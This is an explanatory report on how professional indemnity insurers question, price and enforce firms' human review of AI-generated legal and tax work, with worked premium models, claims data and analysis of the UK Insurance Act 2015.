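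The June 2024 edition of Everywhen's *Solicitors Professional Indemnity Insurance Proposal Form* has no question about AI, but its questions about file audits come closer to the subject of review. A firm that regularly audits its active files must state how many it audits, how often and who does it. Marsh also asks about file audits, but only for a yes or no.

### Questions that lawyers and the Lloyd's market suggest

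In its September 2025 report on errors and omissions insurance, the Lloyd's Market Association suggested nine questions, which it described as illustrative. Only one concerns checking, and it covers both staff training and the firm's procedures for assessing outputs "for accuracy and acceptability". The others cover topics such as the purpose of the AI, the data that staff enter and whether the firm tells third parties that it uses AI. One is about how the firm bills for work involving AI, and the answer might also show whether clients pay for time spent reviewing that work.

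Hopkins went further in his April 2026 presentation to the Association's wordings forum. The first of his seven suggested questions for the proposal form was "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" A firm can't answer that by saying it has a policy. But "would be" lets the firm describe what it intends to do, so an underwriter who wants to know about current practice would do better to ask who checked the output last month.

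The longest list of questions is the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, published in February 2026. It suggests that insurers ask clients in every profession who is responsible for AI outcomes and whether a human always reviews important decisions or work. The client decides what counts as important.

The New Zealand law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts had published that question in almost the same words three months earlier, in *AI risks* (2025), so the two lists are not independent evidence of what insurers want to know.

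### Lawyers, accountants and construction professionals

Browne Jacobson also wrote separate questions for three professions. For law firms, it suggests asking whether they have protocols for human review of all AI-generated legal output before it reaches a court or client, and how they monitor AI use to avoid invented material.

Accountants would have to explain how they verify AI-generated accounts, tax returns and audit reports, and how they make sure AI tools apply current tax law. Other questions concern human oversight when AI helps choose which transactions to audit or judge how large an error must be to matter.

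In construction, an underwriter would ask how the firm checks AI-generated designs against building codes, cost estimates against data from past projects, and property valuations against comparable sales.

A law firm can answer "yes" to the question about protocols, but a construction firm has to explain how it compares the AI's output with something outside the AI, which makes an evasive answer easier to spot. Underwriters could similarly ask lawyers which database the reviewer uses to confirm that each cited case exists. The accountants' question about current tax law is the most relevant to the invented ruling in the tax memo. But the adviser could answer it by naming a reputable research database even if nobody had opened it.

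These are a law firm's suggestions, and insurers may not use them. In construction, though, Lockton's *Construction professionals* reports that underwriters increasingly ask how firms use AI and in many cases ask to see the AI policy. An underwriter who reads the policy can at least see whether it requires human review. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, has reviewed processes and controls at the six largest audit firms, and Browne Jacobson points accountants' underwriters to that review. Underwriters have no such outside review for a small tax practice.

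### What a truthful answer can establish

The table sorts the questions by the most that an underwriter could learn from an honest answer.

| What the answer can establish | Closest question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Does the firm have a policy on AI? | Marsh form |
| A process exists | What procedures does the firm have to assess outputs for accuracy? | Lloyd's Market Association guidance |
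| Who reviews, and with what qualifications | Who would check the output, and what are their qualifications? | Hopkins slide |
| Review took place | How many files does the firm audit, how often, and who audits them? | Everywhen form, not specific to AI |
| Review catches errors | None | None |

Qualifications are only a rough guide to the quality of review, so a partner's name on the form is not enough to show that the review was good. Zarina Lawley of the broker Miller told the Law Gazette that the most expensive claims against solicitors typically arise from the work of senior fee-earners. This doesn't mean that senior people are more careless, because they also handle the largest matters.

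The answer to Everywhen's question is a number, which an insurer could later compare with the firm's records. But an auditor who looks at the file after the work has gone out may check only that the required documents are there. The file for the unread memo contains a qualified colleague's approval, so it would pass that kind of audit.

To learn whether review works, an underwriter would need the detection rate, which is the share of material errors in AI output that a reviewer catches before anyone uses the work. In the earlier example of 20 faulty drafts, the reviewer who caught 15 had a detection rate of 75%. None of these forms or lists includes a question about this rate, and many firms probably couldn't answer one because they have never measured it.

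The nearest substitute is asking whether the firm has had earlier incidents involving AI, which MinterEllisonRuddWatts expects insurers to do. A clean record could mean that the reviewers are good, that the tool rarely makes mistakes, or that clients haven't yet noticed the mistakes.

### Two firms, one answer

Suppose an insurer asks two tax firms whether they have an AI policy and requests brief details. Both reply:

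> Yes. Our policy allows staff to use only approved AI tools. A qualified adviser must review all AI-assisted work before it goes to a client and record approval on the file. All staff receive annual training on the policy.

At one firm, reviewers look up the authorities and regularly send drafts back. At the other, a partner approves the week's memos in a batch on Friday afternoon without opening them. Every sentence in the answer is true of both firms, because it describes their rules, which are the same. If the second firm had written that an adviser "reviews" all the work, instead of "must review" it, the answer would be false, and the insurer might be able to rely on that after a claim.

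Hopkins's question doesn't separate the firms either. Both can name a tax partner with fifteen years' experience.

A firm that answers "no" stands out, but its review isn't always worse. A sole practitioner who checks every citation herself may never have written a policy. Gallagher's *AI in the Practice* warns American law firms that not having a policy is increasingly treated as a risk factor, and in it the broker also offers to help them with one. As more firms take such advice, fewer will answer "no", and underwriters will learn less from the question than they do now.

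### What underwriters believed in 2025

The Lloyd's Market Association survey shows how underwriters judged firms' controls with little information. The Association wrote 65 loss scenarios and let members choose which to answer questions about. It collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters, and published results for only the four most popular scenarios, which had between 6 and 19 responses each.

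The 89% who judged firms' risk management adequate in the professional indemnity scenario were probably 17 of 19 people. They had chosen the scenario themselves, so they weren't a random sample of underwriters. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 99%.

Fifty-six percent of respondents thought it very likely that firms were adequately testing their AI, and 33%, probably 6 people out of 18, did not know. If so, at least four of those six still judged risk management adequate, since only two people in the whole group judged it inadequate.

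The underwriters may have been confident for other reasons. They have long insured these professions, know that firms already supervise junior staff, and had seen few AI claims. But 58% said that a loss of this kind might reach the full policy limit, so they did not think the possible losses were small.

The survey is reasonable evidence of what a small group of people at Lloyd's believed in mid-2025, but it does not show how well firms review AI output. The Association did not ask about human review separately from other risk management and collected no data from the firms. Many respondents found the questions difficult to answer because insurers see little of how firms use AI. An underwriter who already believes that firms have the risk under control also has little reason to ask harder questions on the form.

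### What firms and brokers hear from insurers

MinterEllisonRuddWatts visited its professional indemnity insurers in London in October 2025. The insurers had concentrated on cyber risk during the previous visit, but this time all of them wanted to talk about AI. They were particularly interested in whether professional firms use AI without properly checking the output or put confidential client data into tools the firms don't fully control.

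This is a first-hand account, though from one firm that also advises insurers. It suggests that underwriters care more about human review than the forms imply. In a meeting, an underwriter can also ask follow-up questions, such as what happened the last time a reviewer found a case the AI had invented. A small practice that applies through a broker probably never has such a meeting.

The law firm predicts that insurers will want more over time, including formal procedures and "checks to ensure that those procedures have been followed". An insurer that asked for the results of those checks would be asking whether human review took place.

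Sean Burke of the American broker Jencap describes a less demanding process. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, he called the underwriting of law firms' AI use "largely a check-the-box inquiry" and said that policies will cover firms that use AI as a tool with human oversight and review. If he is right on both points, underwriters are accepting firms on a brief answer about human review, which could decide whether the insurer pays. Burke expects that within 12 to 18 months, firms without documented protocols will no longer get the most competitive terms. That would reward firms for having the documents, whether or not anyone follows them.

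Accounts from England differ in tone. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette in early 2026 of being astonished by how much the insurer asked on the renewal form about AI policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with AI. Marc Rowson, a partner at the broker Lockton, told the paper that insurers want to see "the human element of verification", but that the main question across the market was whether a firm had a risk policy. He did not see insurers asking in detail about what the policy said. Both accounts can be true, since a form can include many questions about AI but cover only policies and plans.

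The paper also reported polls from a Law Society conference on risk and compliance, where the audience was probably more alert to these problems than most lawyers. Even there, 14% agreed that AI was "allowed but largely unmanaged". Almost half said individual fee-earners were responsible for managing its use, and only 24% said the supervising or managing partner was. If fee-earners manage their own AI use, the partner who signs the proposal form may be describing a review they have never seen. Marsh asks how the firm gathered the information for its answers, so an underwriter could find out whether anyone consulted the people who do the work.

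### More AI questions and shorter forms in 2026

Questions about AI have become more common since 2023, but not much more probing. In August 2023, Gallagher's *Law Firms Analyzing and Addressing the Risks of AI Tools* told firms to prepare for questions about how and why they used AI, whether they had a policy or controls, and whether they told clients. Marsh's 2026 question is similar to these.

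Later in 2026, Rowson told the Law Gazette that AI was the most notable addition to solicitors' proposal forms. He said the insurers that had added questions wanted a summary of the firm's AI use, not "a forensic questioning". John Wooldridge of the broker Howden said most insurers would accept short declarations instead of lengthy forms.

Competition helps to explain this. Insurers were entering the solicitors' market and none were leaving, and brokers had complained that the forms took too long to complete. An insurer that demanded proof of review might have lost the firm to a rival that accepted a paragraph instead.

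Insurers are also asking less often. According to Howden, 44% of firms chose policies longer than 12 months in April 2026, up from 9% in 2023, and the longer policies typically ran for 18 months. Molyneux, an executive at a property software company, wrote in *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form* that firms typically complete a full form only every three years. That interval is uncertain because Molyneux works outside insurance and was passing on what others had reported. If it is right, an insurer could still be relying in 2029 on a description of AI review that a firm wrote in 2026. Firms must still disclose important changes at renewal, but someone has to recognise that colleagues' checks on AI drafts have changed enough to mention.

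Regulators may push insurers to ask for more. On 17 August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority warned that people who supervise junior lawyers may breach their own duties if inadequate review lets false citations through. Lawley advised firms to describe their AI policies, procedures, risk controls and training in their renewal submissions, even though insurers were accepting less. She also said that firms can help their case by showing that high-risk matters are reviewed at several points, whoever did the work.

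Fenwick has warned American policyholders that insurers may narrow AI cover in 2026 renewals through new exclusions, application questions and the positions underwriters record in their own files. A firm might find the wording of its renewed policy unchanged, even though the underwriter has noted that the insurer accepted the firm because a qualified person reviews everything.

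## How review could enter the premium

An underwriter who knew that a firm's reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes would expect fewer claims from that firm and could charge it less. No insurer appears to have published a discount for reviewing AI output, or a surcharge for not reviewing it. American insurers file pricing rules with state regulators, and one of those filings might contain such a term. For now, a firm's premium depends mainly on its size, its type of work and its past claims.

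### How insurers set the price today

For law firms in England and Wales, the basic figure is the "rate", the premium as a percentage of the firm's revenue. According to Lockton's *Portfolio Analysis*, which draws on renewals at about 1,600 firms, a high-street family law firm will probably pay a much lower rate than a residential property specialist. Property work has long produced many claims.

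Rates have been falling as insurers compete for firms. Legal Futures' *Law firms saving on PII as “favourable” market continues* reports that the primary layer, the first slice of a firm's cover, cost an average of 11% less as a share of revenue in 2025/26. Lockton's clients also increased their fee income by about 9% on average, so a firm that matched both averages would have paid only about 3% less in pounds.

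American insurers usually price lawyers' cover by the number of lawyers rather than by fees. Lawyers Mutual's *Why Professional Liability Premiums Change* explains that the premium is generally the number of attorneys multiplied by a rate per attorney, with some adjustments. One adjustment is for claims-made cover, since a newly insured lawyer has little past work that could lead to a claim. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* describes rates per attorney as largely flat.

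Zarina Lawley of the broker Miller told the Law Gazette that any premium reduction depends on the firm's current rate and its loss ratio, which is the cost of its claims divided by its premiums. Gallagher's *What the Claims Data Actually Says* says that underwriters base pricing decisions on data about which practice areas and mistakes lead to claims. The actuarial text *Principles of Ratemaking* cautions, though, that even the most refined rate manual contains estimates of average cost, which rest partly on professional judgement. Underwriters have few statistics on AI errors, so they must rely on judgement more than usual.

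AI also makes fees and headcount less reliable measures of risk. Suppose a tax firm uses AI to write twice as many memos with the same staff and total fees. Clients now have twice as many memos that might be wrong, but neither measure has changed, so the premium stays the same. If the firm instead writes the same number of memos and passes the savings on to clients, its fees fall and its premium may fall with them, although the risk is no lower. To price AI-assisted work, an insurer would need at least a rough count of the documents it covers.

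### Filed credits and debits in the United States

American regulators limit insurers' freedom to charge one firm less than another. According to DISB's *Insurance Rates/Rules Filing*, insurers in Washington, DC must file their rates and rules with the city's insurance regulator, and the rates must be adequate, not excessive and not unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that charged two similar firms different prices because of how they review AI outputs would need grounds for expecting different costs.

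Filed rules can leave room for judgement through schedule rating, in which the underwriter adds or subtracts a percentage for listed features of the business. PCRB's *Section VII Schedule Rating Plan*, which covers workers' compensation insurance in Pennsylvania, lets the underwriter move the price by up to 10% in either direction for the qualifications of employees, and by up to 5% for extraordinary safety programmes. The listed credits add up to 65%, but the plan caps the total at 25%. The Texas Department of Insurance publishes the maximum for each workers' compensation insurer in the state, which is as high as 40% for some.

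Lawyers' insurers may use different percentages. A similar schedule for professional firms could easily include a credit for human review of AI output, but deciding which firms deserve it would be harder.

### Discounts for things close to review

Medical malpractice insurance offers a precedent for reducing premiums when people follow a process. URMC's *Malpractice Differential* describes a 15% reduction in 2026 premiums for participants insured through the University of Rochester's programme. To qualify, they must complete one activity, such as an online course, from each of two lists and send in an application. A clinician who learned nothing from the course still gets the reduction, but the insurer can easily confirm that the clinician took the course. An insurer has no equally easy way to confirm that a lawyer examined a memo.

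Lawyers Mutual has a partnership with Querious, which makes an AI notetaker for lawyers. The insurer's customers get a discount on the subscription, not on their premium.

Other insurers price the tool instead of the people who check it. Armilla, which specialises in AI cover, combines evidence of how a company governs its AI with a technical evaluation of the system, according to its *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI*. The ABA Journal reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offers law firms cover for their own losses from AI tools and for claims by others. Legal Futures' *Lawtech firm launches “world-first” insurance guarantee for GenAI* describes a policy that covers errors by Orbital Witness, a tool that checks property titles, so that a law firm would not have to claim on its own professional indemnity insurance. An insurer can test one tool on thousands of questions and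 apply the result to every firm that uses it, but it would have to test reviewers firm by firm.

Lawyers and brokers expect premiums to depend more on firms' controls. Francis-Pike and colleagues think pricing models may come to reflect the quality of a firm's governance, rather than only sector averages. Legal Futures reports that Lockton expects insurers to reward firms that can show investment in governance, but also expects premium rates to stay broadly stable for the next year or two. Neither forecast includes a figure for the reward.

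### Turning missed errors into a premium

A simple model gives a sense of what that figure could be. The insurer's average annual cost from errors in a firm's AI-assisted work is:

> Expected loss = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × chance that a surviving error becomes a claim × average cost of a claim

The premium must also pay for the insurer's expenses and profit:

> Premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit)

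If 35p of every pound of premium goes to expenses and profit, 65p is left for claims, so the insurer divides the expected loss by 0.65 to get the premium.

The firm and all the numbers in this example are invented. The firm produces 20,000 AI-assisted documents a year, and 2% of the drafts contain a material error. One in 2,000 errors that reach a client leads to a claim, which costs the insurer £150,000 on average. In a careful version of the firm, reviewers catch 80% of the errors. In a careless version, they approve almost everything and catch only the 10% that are too obvious to miss.

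| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| Drafts with a material error | 400 | 400 |
| Errors that reach clients | 80 | 360 |
| Expected claims a year | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Expected loss a year | £6,000 | £27,000 |
| Premium for AI errors | about £9,200 | about £41,500 |

The careful firm can expect a claim about every 25 years and the careless firm about every five and a half. The careless firm should pay 4.5 times as much, because 90% of its errors get through, compared with 20% of the careful firm's. That ratio does not depend on the error rate, the cost of a claim or the chance that a missed error leads to one, as long as these are the same for both firms. An insurer that could measure detection rates could therefore set one firm's premium relative to another's, even if it was unsure of the overall price level.

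The model treats all material errors alike. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors but miss the most expensive ones, they save the insurer much less than the table suggests.

The premiums in the table also cover only AI errors. If the careless firm's whole premium were £300,000, adopting the careful firm's review would reduce that premium by about 11%. A 25% cap like Pennsylvania's would allow that discount. The cap would start to limit the discount once AI errors accounted for about a third of the careless firm's whole premium.

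### What five years without a claim would reveal

Insurers already charge less to firms with good claims records, but in this example they would need a very long time to identify careless reviewers from claims alone. If claims arrive independently, the careful firm has an 82% chance of going five years without one, and the careless firm has a 41% chance. Five years without a claim is therefore only twice as likely under real review as under rubber-stamping, a likelihood ratio of 2.

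An insurer that initially gives each possibility a 50% chance would charge about £25,400, the average of the two correct premiums. Five claim-free years would raise the chance that the firm is careful to 67% and lower the premium to about £20,000. A careful firm would still pay more than twice its correct premium.

A single claim can also make a careful firm look careless. After one claim in five years, the same calculation gives a 31% chance that the firm is careful and a premium of about £31,500. But 18% of careful firms will have at least one claim in that time through bad luck.

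Delayed claims make the record even less useful. If clients take two years to discover a mistake and make a claim, a five-year record reflects only the first three years of AI-assisted work, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5. Even without delay, the insurer would need about 21 claim-free years to reach a ratio of 20. By then the firm would have different reviewers and would probably be using very different AI.

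### Why a discount would not pay for the review

Suppose real review takes ten minutes per document and a reviewer's time costs £100 an hour. Reviewing 20,000 documents then takes about 3,300 hours and costs about £333,000. The careful firm's premium is only about £32,300 lower than the careless firm's, so the review costs roughly ten times what it saves in premium. That saving would pay for about 58 seconds of review per document.

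Review can still be worth the money. Most of the errors in the example never lead to a claim, but they can harm clients, lose the firm work or expose its staff to discipline. The careful firm catches 280 more errors a year than the careless one, at a cost of about £1,190 each. Review is worthwhile if avoiding an average error is worth at least that much to the firm and its clients, but the premium would reflect only about £115 of that value per error.

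A firm could get more from a discount by concentrating on its riskiest documents. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 documents, such as advice on major sales, account for half of the expected loss. If the careless firm raised its detection rate to 80% on those documents alone, its premium should fall by about £16,200. The extra review, at ten minutes per document, would cost £16,700. An insurer might therefore achieve more by asking how the firm reviews its high-value advice than whether it reviews everything.

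A discount that depends only on the firm's word creates a worse incentive, because a partner who signs a statement that staff review AI outputs saves £32,300 whether or not the firm spends the £333,000 needed to make it true. The discount would encourage real review only if the insurer had some chance of catching a false statement and could penalise the firm for it.

### Changing the assumptions

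The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Each row below changes only one part of the example.

| Change | Better firm's premium | Worse firm's premium | Difference | Chance of five claim-free years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £9,200 | £41,500 | £32,300 | 82% and 41% |
| 0.5% of drafts contain a material error | £2,300 | £10,400 | £8,100 | 95% and 80% |
| Detection rates are 60% and 40% | £18,500 | £27,700 | £9,200 | 67% and 55% |
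| 1 in 200 surviving errors becomes a claim | £92,300 | £415,400 | £323,100 | 14% and 0.01% |
| A claim costs £1.5 million | £92,300 | £415,400 | £323,100 | 82% and 41% |

Better AI tools make review less valuable to insurers because there are fewer errors to catch. They also make it even harder to identify careless firms from their claims.

The last two rows have the same premiums, and in both the saving nearly covers the cost of review, but they differ in how much the insurer can learn from a firm's claims record. When claims are common, a careless firm is almost certain to have one within five years, so the insurer can rely on the record and doesn't need to know much about how the firm reviews its work. When claims are rare but expensive, the insurer has as much money at stake but can learn very little from the record. Direct evidence of review is therefore most valuable for work such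 as large transactions, where one mistake can cost millions.

The average cost is easy to get wrong because many claims end without compensation. LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in Ontario, paid no compensation on about 89% of the claims it closed in 2025, and over a third cost it nothing. If only 11% of claims ended in compensation, and those averaged the £150,000 in the example, the average compensation across all claims would be £16,500. The insurer would have to add defence costs, but using £150,000 for every claim would probably still overstate the premium several times over.

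### Excess, sublimits and refusal

An insurer can also respond to weak review by keeping the premium the same and offering worse terms. Raising the excess has the advantage that the firm bears more of the cost of its own carelessness, even if the insurer never finds out about it. With an excess of £25,000, the careful firm would pay an average of £1,000 a year towards its claims and the careless firm £4,500. With an excess of £100,000, they would pay £4,000 and £18,000.

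A careless firm with a large excess may not expect a claim and may ignore the extra cost until one arrives. A small practice might then be unable to pay £100,000, which could leave the client without full compensation.

A sublimit also shifts cost to the firm. If the insurer capped payment at £100,000 for each AI-related claim, the firm would pay the remaining £50,000 of a £150,000 claim. The careless firm's premium could fall by a third, to about £27,700, but it would pay an average of £9,000 a year towards claims itself. A firm that compared only the premiums might mistake this for cheaper insurance.

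Solicitors in England and Wales have some protection from this. The Law Gazette reports that sole practitioners and partnerships must have at least £2 million of cover and incorporated firms at least £3 million. A £100,000 sublimit on AI claims would be hard to reconcile with those minimums, though an insurer might include one in any cover above the minimum.

An insurer's harshest response is to refuse cover, because a firm that is required to have insurance may have to close without it. After the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with £60 million of client money missing, some insurers added questions to identify other firms that had grown very quickly. John Wooldridge of the broker Howden expects insurers to be less willing to cover such firms. Insurers could react the same way to AI if careless review caused a similarly large loss.

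### What insurers' claims show so far

The best evidence on AI claims against lawyers is still a 2026 survey by the brokerage EPIC, in which seven of 13 insurers reported an increase. According to EPIC, the 13 insure more than 80% of the Am Law 200, the 200 American law firms with the highest revenue.

Sullivan (2026), in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, explains that the survey asked insurers about actual malpractice claims, not their worries, but the published results don't include the number or cost of AI claims. An insurer that went from no claims to one would give the same answer as one that went from ten to fifty. The results are good evidence that such claims now exist, but an actuary could not use them to estimate how often an AI error becomes a claim or how much that claim costs.

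Eight of these 13 insurers reported that claims overall had become more frequent, and 11 reported materially higher spending on defence. Most planned to raise rates in 2026. EPIC links those plans to the cost of defending claims, so an American firm may pay more at renewal for reasons unrelated to its AI review.

The largest losses also come from work that gets little attention in the debate about AI. Sullivan reports that the insurers had 15 claims of $100 million or more, and that only one appears to have involved litigation. Most of the others seem to have come from business transactions. An AI error in a merger agreement could therefore cost an insurer far more than a brief that cites invented cases, although none of the 15 claims is known to have involved AI.

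British insurers seem to have seen less. Wooldridge told the Law Gazette that there had been no significant AI-related claims to date, though he expected that to change. Frank Maher, a partner at the law firm Keystone Law, had seen only limited exposure, mainly the risk that courts would order lawyers to pay costs over invented citations.

### Why sanctions are a poor guide to claims

Much more information is available about AI errors in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented content. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

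The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth quarter, with more than a month left. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the error rate is falling, and the number of cases could drop without any improvement in human review.

Few of these cases are likely to cost a professional indemnity insurer much. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of them involve people representing themselves, so there is no firm to insure. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that just over 370 decisions in Charlotin's database involved accusations against lawyers.

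Even when a court fines a lawyer, the client has a claim only if the mistake left the client worse off, for example because the court rejected an argument that a real authority would have supported. Costs orders are closer than fines to an insured loss because they repay money someone else spent. After a junior associate at Pinsent Masons sent the High Court a letter with a bogus citation, the firm agreed to meet the additional costs. Whether an insurer reimburses such costs depends on the policy. Sean Burke of the broker Jencap told IA Magazine that an insurer might treat a brief with six invented cases and no adequate verification as falling outside legal services.

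The database also leaves out errors that courts never discuss. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. In most litigation, an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case, but a private tax memo has no opposing lawyer to check it. The client may discover an invented ruling in the memo only when the tax authority refuses the relief claimed. A count of court decisions can't provide the error rate, the detection rate or the chance of a claim, because nobody knows how many documents contained unnoticed errors.

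### When one faulty model causes many claims

The premium calculation assumed that claims arrive independently, but a fault in a popular AI tool could produce many at once. Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026) reports that Lloyd's underwriters think such an event could hit professional indemnity harder than any other type of cover.

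Aggregation rules determine whether several related losses count as one claim or many, and therefore how many times the firm pays its excess and how many times the insurer's limit applies. Francis-Pike and colleagues warn that these rules could be difficult to apply to an AI tool that repeatedly causes an error.

Suppose the tax adviser's tool puts the same invented ruling into memos for several clients, and each client loses £150,000. The adviser has a £25,000 excess and a £2 million limit for each claim, with no cap on the total for the year.

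| Clients affected | Total loss | Insurer pays if this is one claim | Insurer pays if these are separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £750,000 | £725,000 | £625,000 |
| 16 | £2.4 million | £2 million | £2 million |
| 30 | £4.5 million | £2 million | £3.75 million |

With five clients, the firm is better off if the losses count as one claim, because it pays the excess only once. With 30 clients, it would have to pay £2.5 million itself if the losses counted as one claim, but only £750,000 if they counted separately. Neither the firm nor the insurer can know in advance which reading it will prefer.

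Human review could affect whether claims are combined. Suppose a policy combines all claims arising from "the same act or omission". If a colleague approved each of 30 memos separately, the firm could argue that it made 30 separate mistakes. If software sent out all the memos, the insurer could point to the firm's single decision to let it do so. The faulty tool might count as the cause in both cases if the clause instead combined claims with "the same underlying cause". These wordings are invented, but American courts regularly deal with such disputes over "related claims", a topic that Troutman's *Notable Professional Liability Insurance Decisions of 2025* covers.

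Insurers already worry about a "sideways loss", in which one firm has several claims that each reach the full limit. Lockton says co-insurance, where two or more insurers share a firm's cover, helps protect them from this. The share of Lockton's law firms with co-insurance rose from 7% in 2023/24 to 23% in 2025/26. Price competition also encouraged the rise, which Lockton doesn't attribute to AI.

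Sharing one firm's risk helps much less if the same tool fails at many firms. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 copies of the careful firm. Each year it collects £9.2 million in premiums for AI errors and expects 40 claims costing £6 million. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely be far from that. But suppose half of the expected claims come from a shared fault that appears once in 20 years. In 19 of those years the insurer pays for about 20 claims, or £3 million, and the business looks very profitable. In the other year it pays for 420 claims, or £63 million.

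The average is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same premium. But an insurer facing the shared fault would need more capital or reinsurance to survive the bad year, and it would have to charge for that. The bad year could be worse than these numbers, because once one client discovers the invented ruling, publicity will lead others to check their own advice.

Review matters more to the insurer in that year than in an ordinary one. With 1,000 careless firms, the same shared fault would lead to 1,890 claims and cost £283.5 million. But the 80% detection rate may not hold when every firm faces the same convincing mistake, especially if reviewers use the faulty tool to check its own output. A reviewer who looks up the ruling in the tribunal's own records would still find that it does not exist.

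## What happens when the declared review did not take place

Suppose the tax adviser wrote on its proposal form, "All AI output is reviewed by a qualified person." A colleague then approved the memo without opening it, and the client now wants £400,000. The insurer learns this from the claim file. Whether it must still pay depends on whether the statement appears only on the form or also in the policy, which country's law applies, and whether a professional regulator sets the policy's terms.

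### Four uses of the same sentence

A representation is a statement the firm makes before the insurer agrees to the policy. A warranty is a promise in the policy that something is true or that the firm will do something. A condition precedent is a requirement the firm must meet before the insurer has to pay. For example, RICS (2024), the surveyors' professional body, set policy wording that required UK firms to notify the insurer within two working days of certain notices in construction disputes. The insurer could also turn the firm's declaration about review into an exclusion.

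The table shows how each would generally work in the UK, with invented wordings.

| Form | Wording | What the insurer must show | How the firm can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | "A qualified person reviews all AI output" (on the proposal form) | The statement was wrong, and the insurer would otherwise have refused cover or changed the terms | The statement was substantially correct |
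| Warranty | "The firm warrants that a qualified person will review all AI output" | The firm broke the promise | The breach could not have increased the risk of this loss |
| Condition precedent | "The firm must have a qualified person review AI output before the insurer is liable" | Usually, that the firm did not meet the condition | The breach could not have increased the risk of this loss |
| Exclusion | "This policy does not cover AI output that no qualified person reviewed" | The loss falls within the exclusion | An exception restores the cover |

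The burden of proof matters because it's hard to prove whether somebody read a document. The unread memo has a qualified colleague's approval on file, which helps the firm if the insurer has to prove that nobody read it. But an insurer can word a condition so that the firm has to prove the review took place, and then the approval may be the firm's only evidence.

### What a UK firm has to tell its insurer

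Section 3 of the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make "a fair presentation of the risk" before it buys a policy. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk or its choice of terms. Statements of fact, such as "we review all AI output", must be substantially correct. Statements of expectation or belief, such as "we expect to review all AI output next year", need only be made in good faith.

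A firm can therefore breach the duty without writing anything false. The firm whose partner approves memos unread on Fridays can truthfully write that a qualified adviser "must review" them. But a prudent insurer would want to know about the partner's habit, so the firm should probably have disclosed it. Section 3 excuses a firm from volunteering information the insurer has waived. The firm could argue, more strongly if the form was short, that the insurer waived this information by asking only whether a policy existed.

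A firm can rely on ignorance only to a limited extent. For the purposes of disclosure, the Act treats it as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, including anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. The firm also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, such as asking the reviewers what they do. If the managing partner states as fact that people review every AI output, and they don't, the firm breaches its duty even if the partner believed the statement.

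### What the insurer can do about a false statement

Section 8 of the Act gives the insurer a remedy only if it shows that, without the breach, it would have refused the policy or agreed only to different terms. If it also shows that the breach was deliberate or reckless, it can avoid the policy (treat it as if it had never existed), refuse all claims and keep the premium. A breach is reckless if the firm did not care whether it was breaching the duty.

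For other breaches, Schedule 1 tries to put the insurer in the position it would have been in with a fair presentation. An insurer that would have refused the firm altogether can avoid the policy but must return the premium. If it would have added an exclusion or a larger excess, it can apply that term now. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion:

> Share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

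If the insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £25,000, it pays 40%. On the £400,000 claim, it would normally owe £375,000 after the £25,000 excess, so it pays £150,000 and the adviser pays the other £250,000. If the insurer would also have set a £100,000 excess, it pays 40% of £300,000, or £120,000. If it would have insisted on an absolute AI exclusion, it pays nothing.

The reduction also applies to claims unrelated to AI, because Schedule 1 does not require any link between the false statement and the loss. If a client sued the firm over a missed filing deadline, the insurer would still pay only 40%.

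However, the insurer has to prove the £25,000 figure, and the law firm Weightmans pointed out that this could open insurers' pricing models to challenge. Many insurers would find the higher figure hard to support, since none appears to publish a discount for reviewing AI output. An insurer that charges careful and careless firms the same premium on the same terms has no remedy unless the breach was serious enough that it would have refused to insure the firm.

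The 40% example also assumes an unusually large difference in price. In the earlier model, the careless firm's whole premium was £300,000, and good review would have reduced it by £32,300. If that firm had obtained the discount with an honest but false statement, the insurer would pay about 89% of each claim, and the adviser would lose about £40,000 of the £375,000.

### When the policy itself requires review

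Insurers used to turn proposal answers into warranties with a clause that made the form the "basis of the contract". A firm could then lose its cover over one wrong answer, even if the answer made no difference to the risk. Section 9 of the Act bans such clauses, and section 16 prevents insurers from contracting out of the ban. An insurer that wants a binding promise of human review has to write the promise into the policy.

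Under Section 10, breaking such a promise suspends cover until the firm remedies the breach. Previously, it ended the insurer's liability for everything that happened afterwards. The insurer does not have to pay for losses that occur during the suspension, or that result from something that happens during it. Suppose a colleague sends out the memo unread, but another checks and corrects it before the client sells the division. The firm then has a good argument that it remedied the breach, because the risk is essentially what both sides originally expected.

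Section 11 prevents an insurer from relying on a breach of a term if the firm shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". It applies to terms that reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, but not to terms that define the risk as a whole. If a firm sends out one memo unread and reviews another properly but misses an error, the insurer cannot refuse a claim on the second memo because the first was not reviewed.

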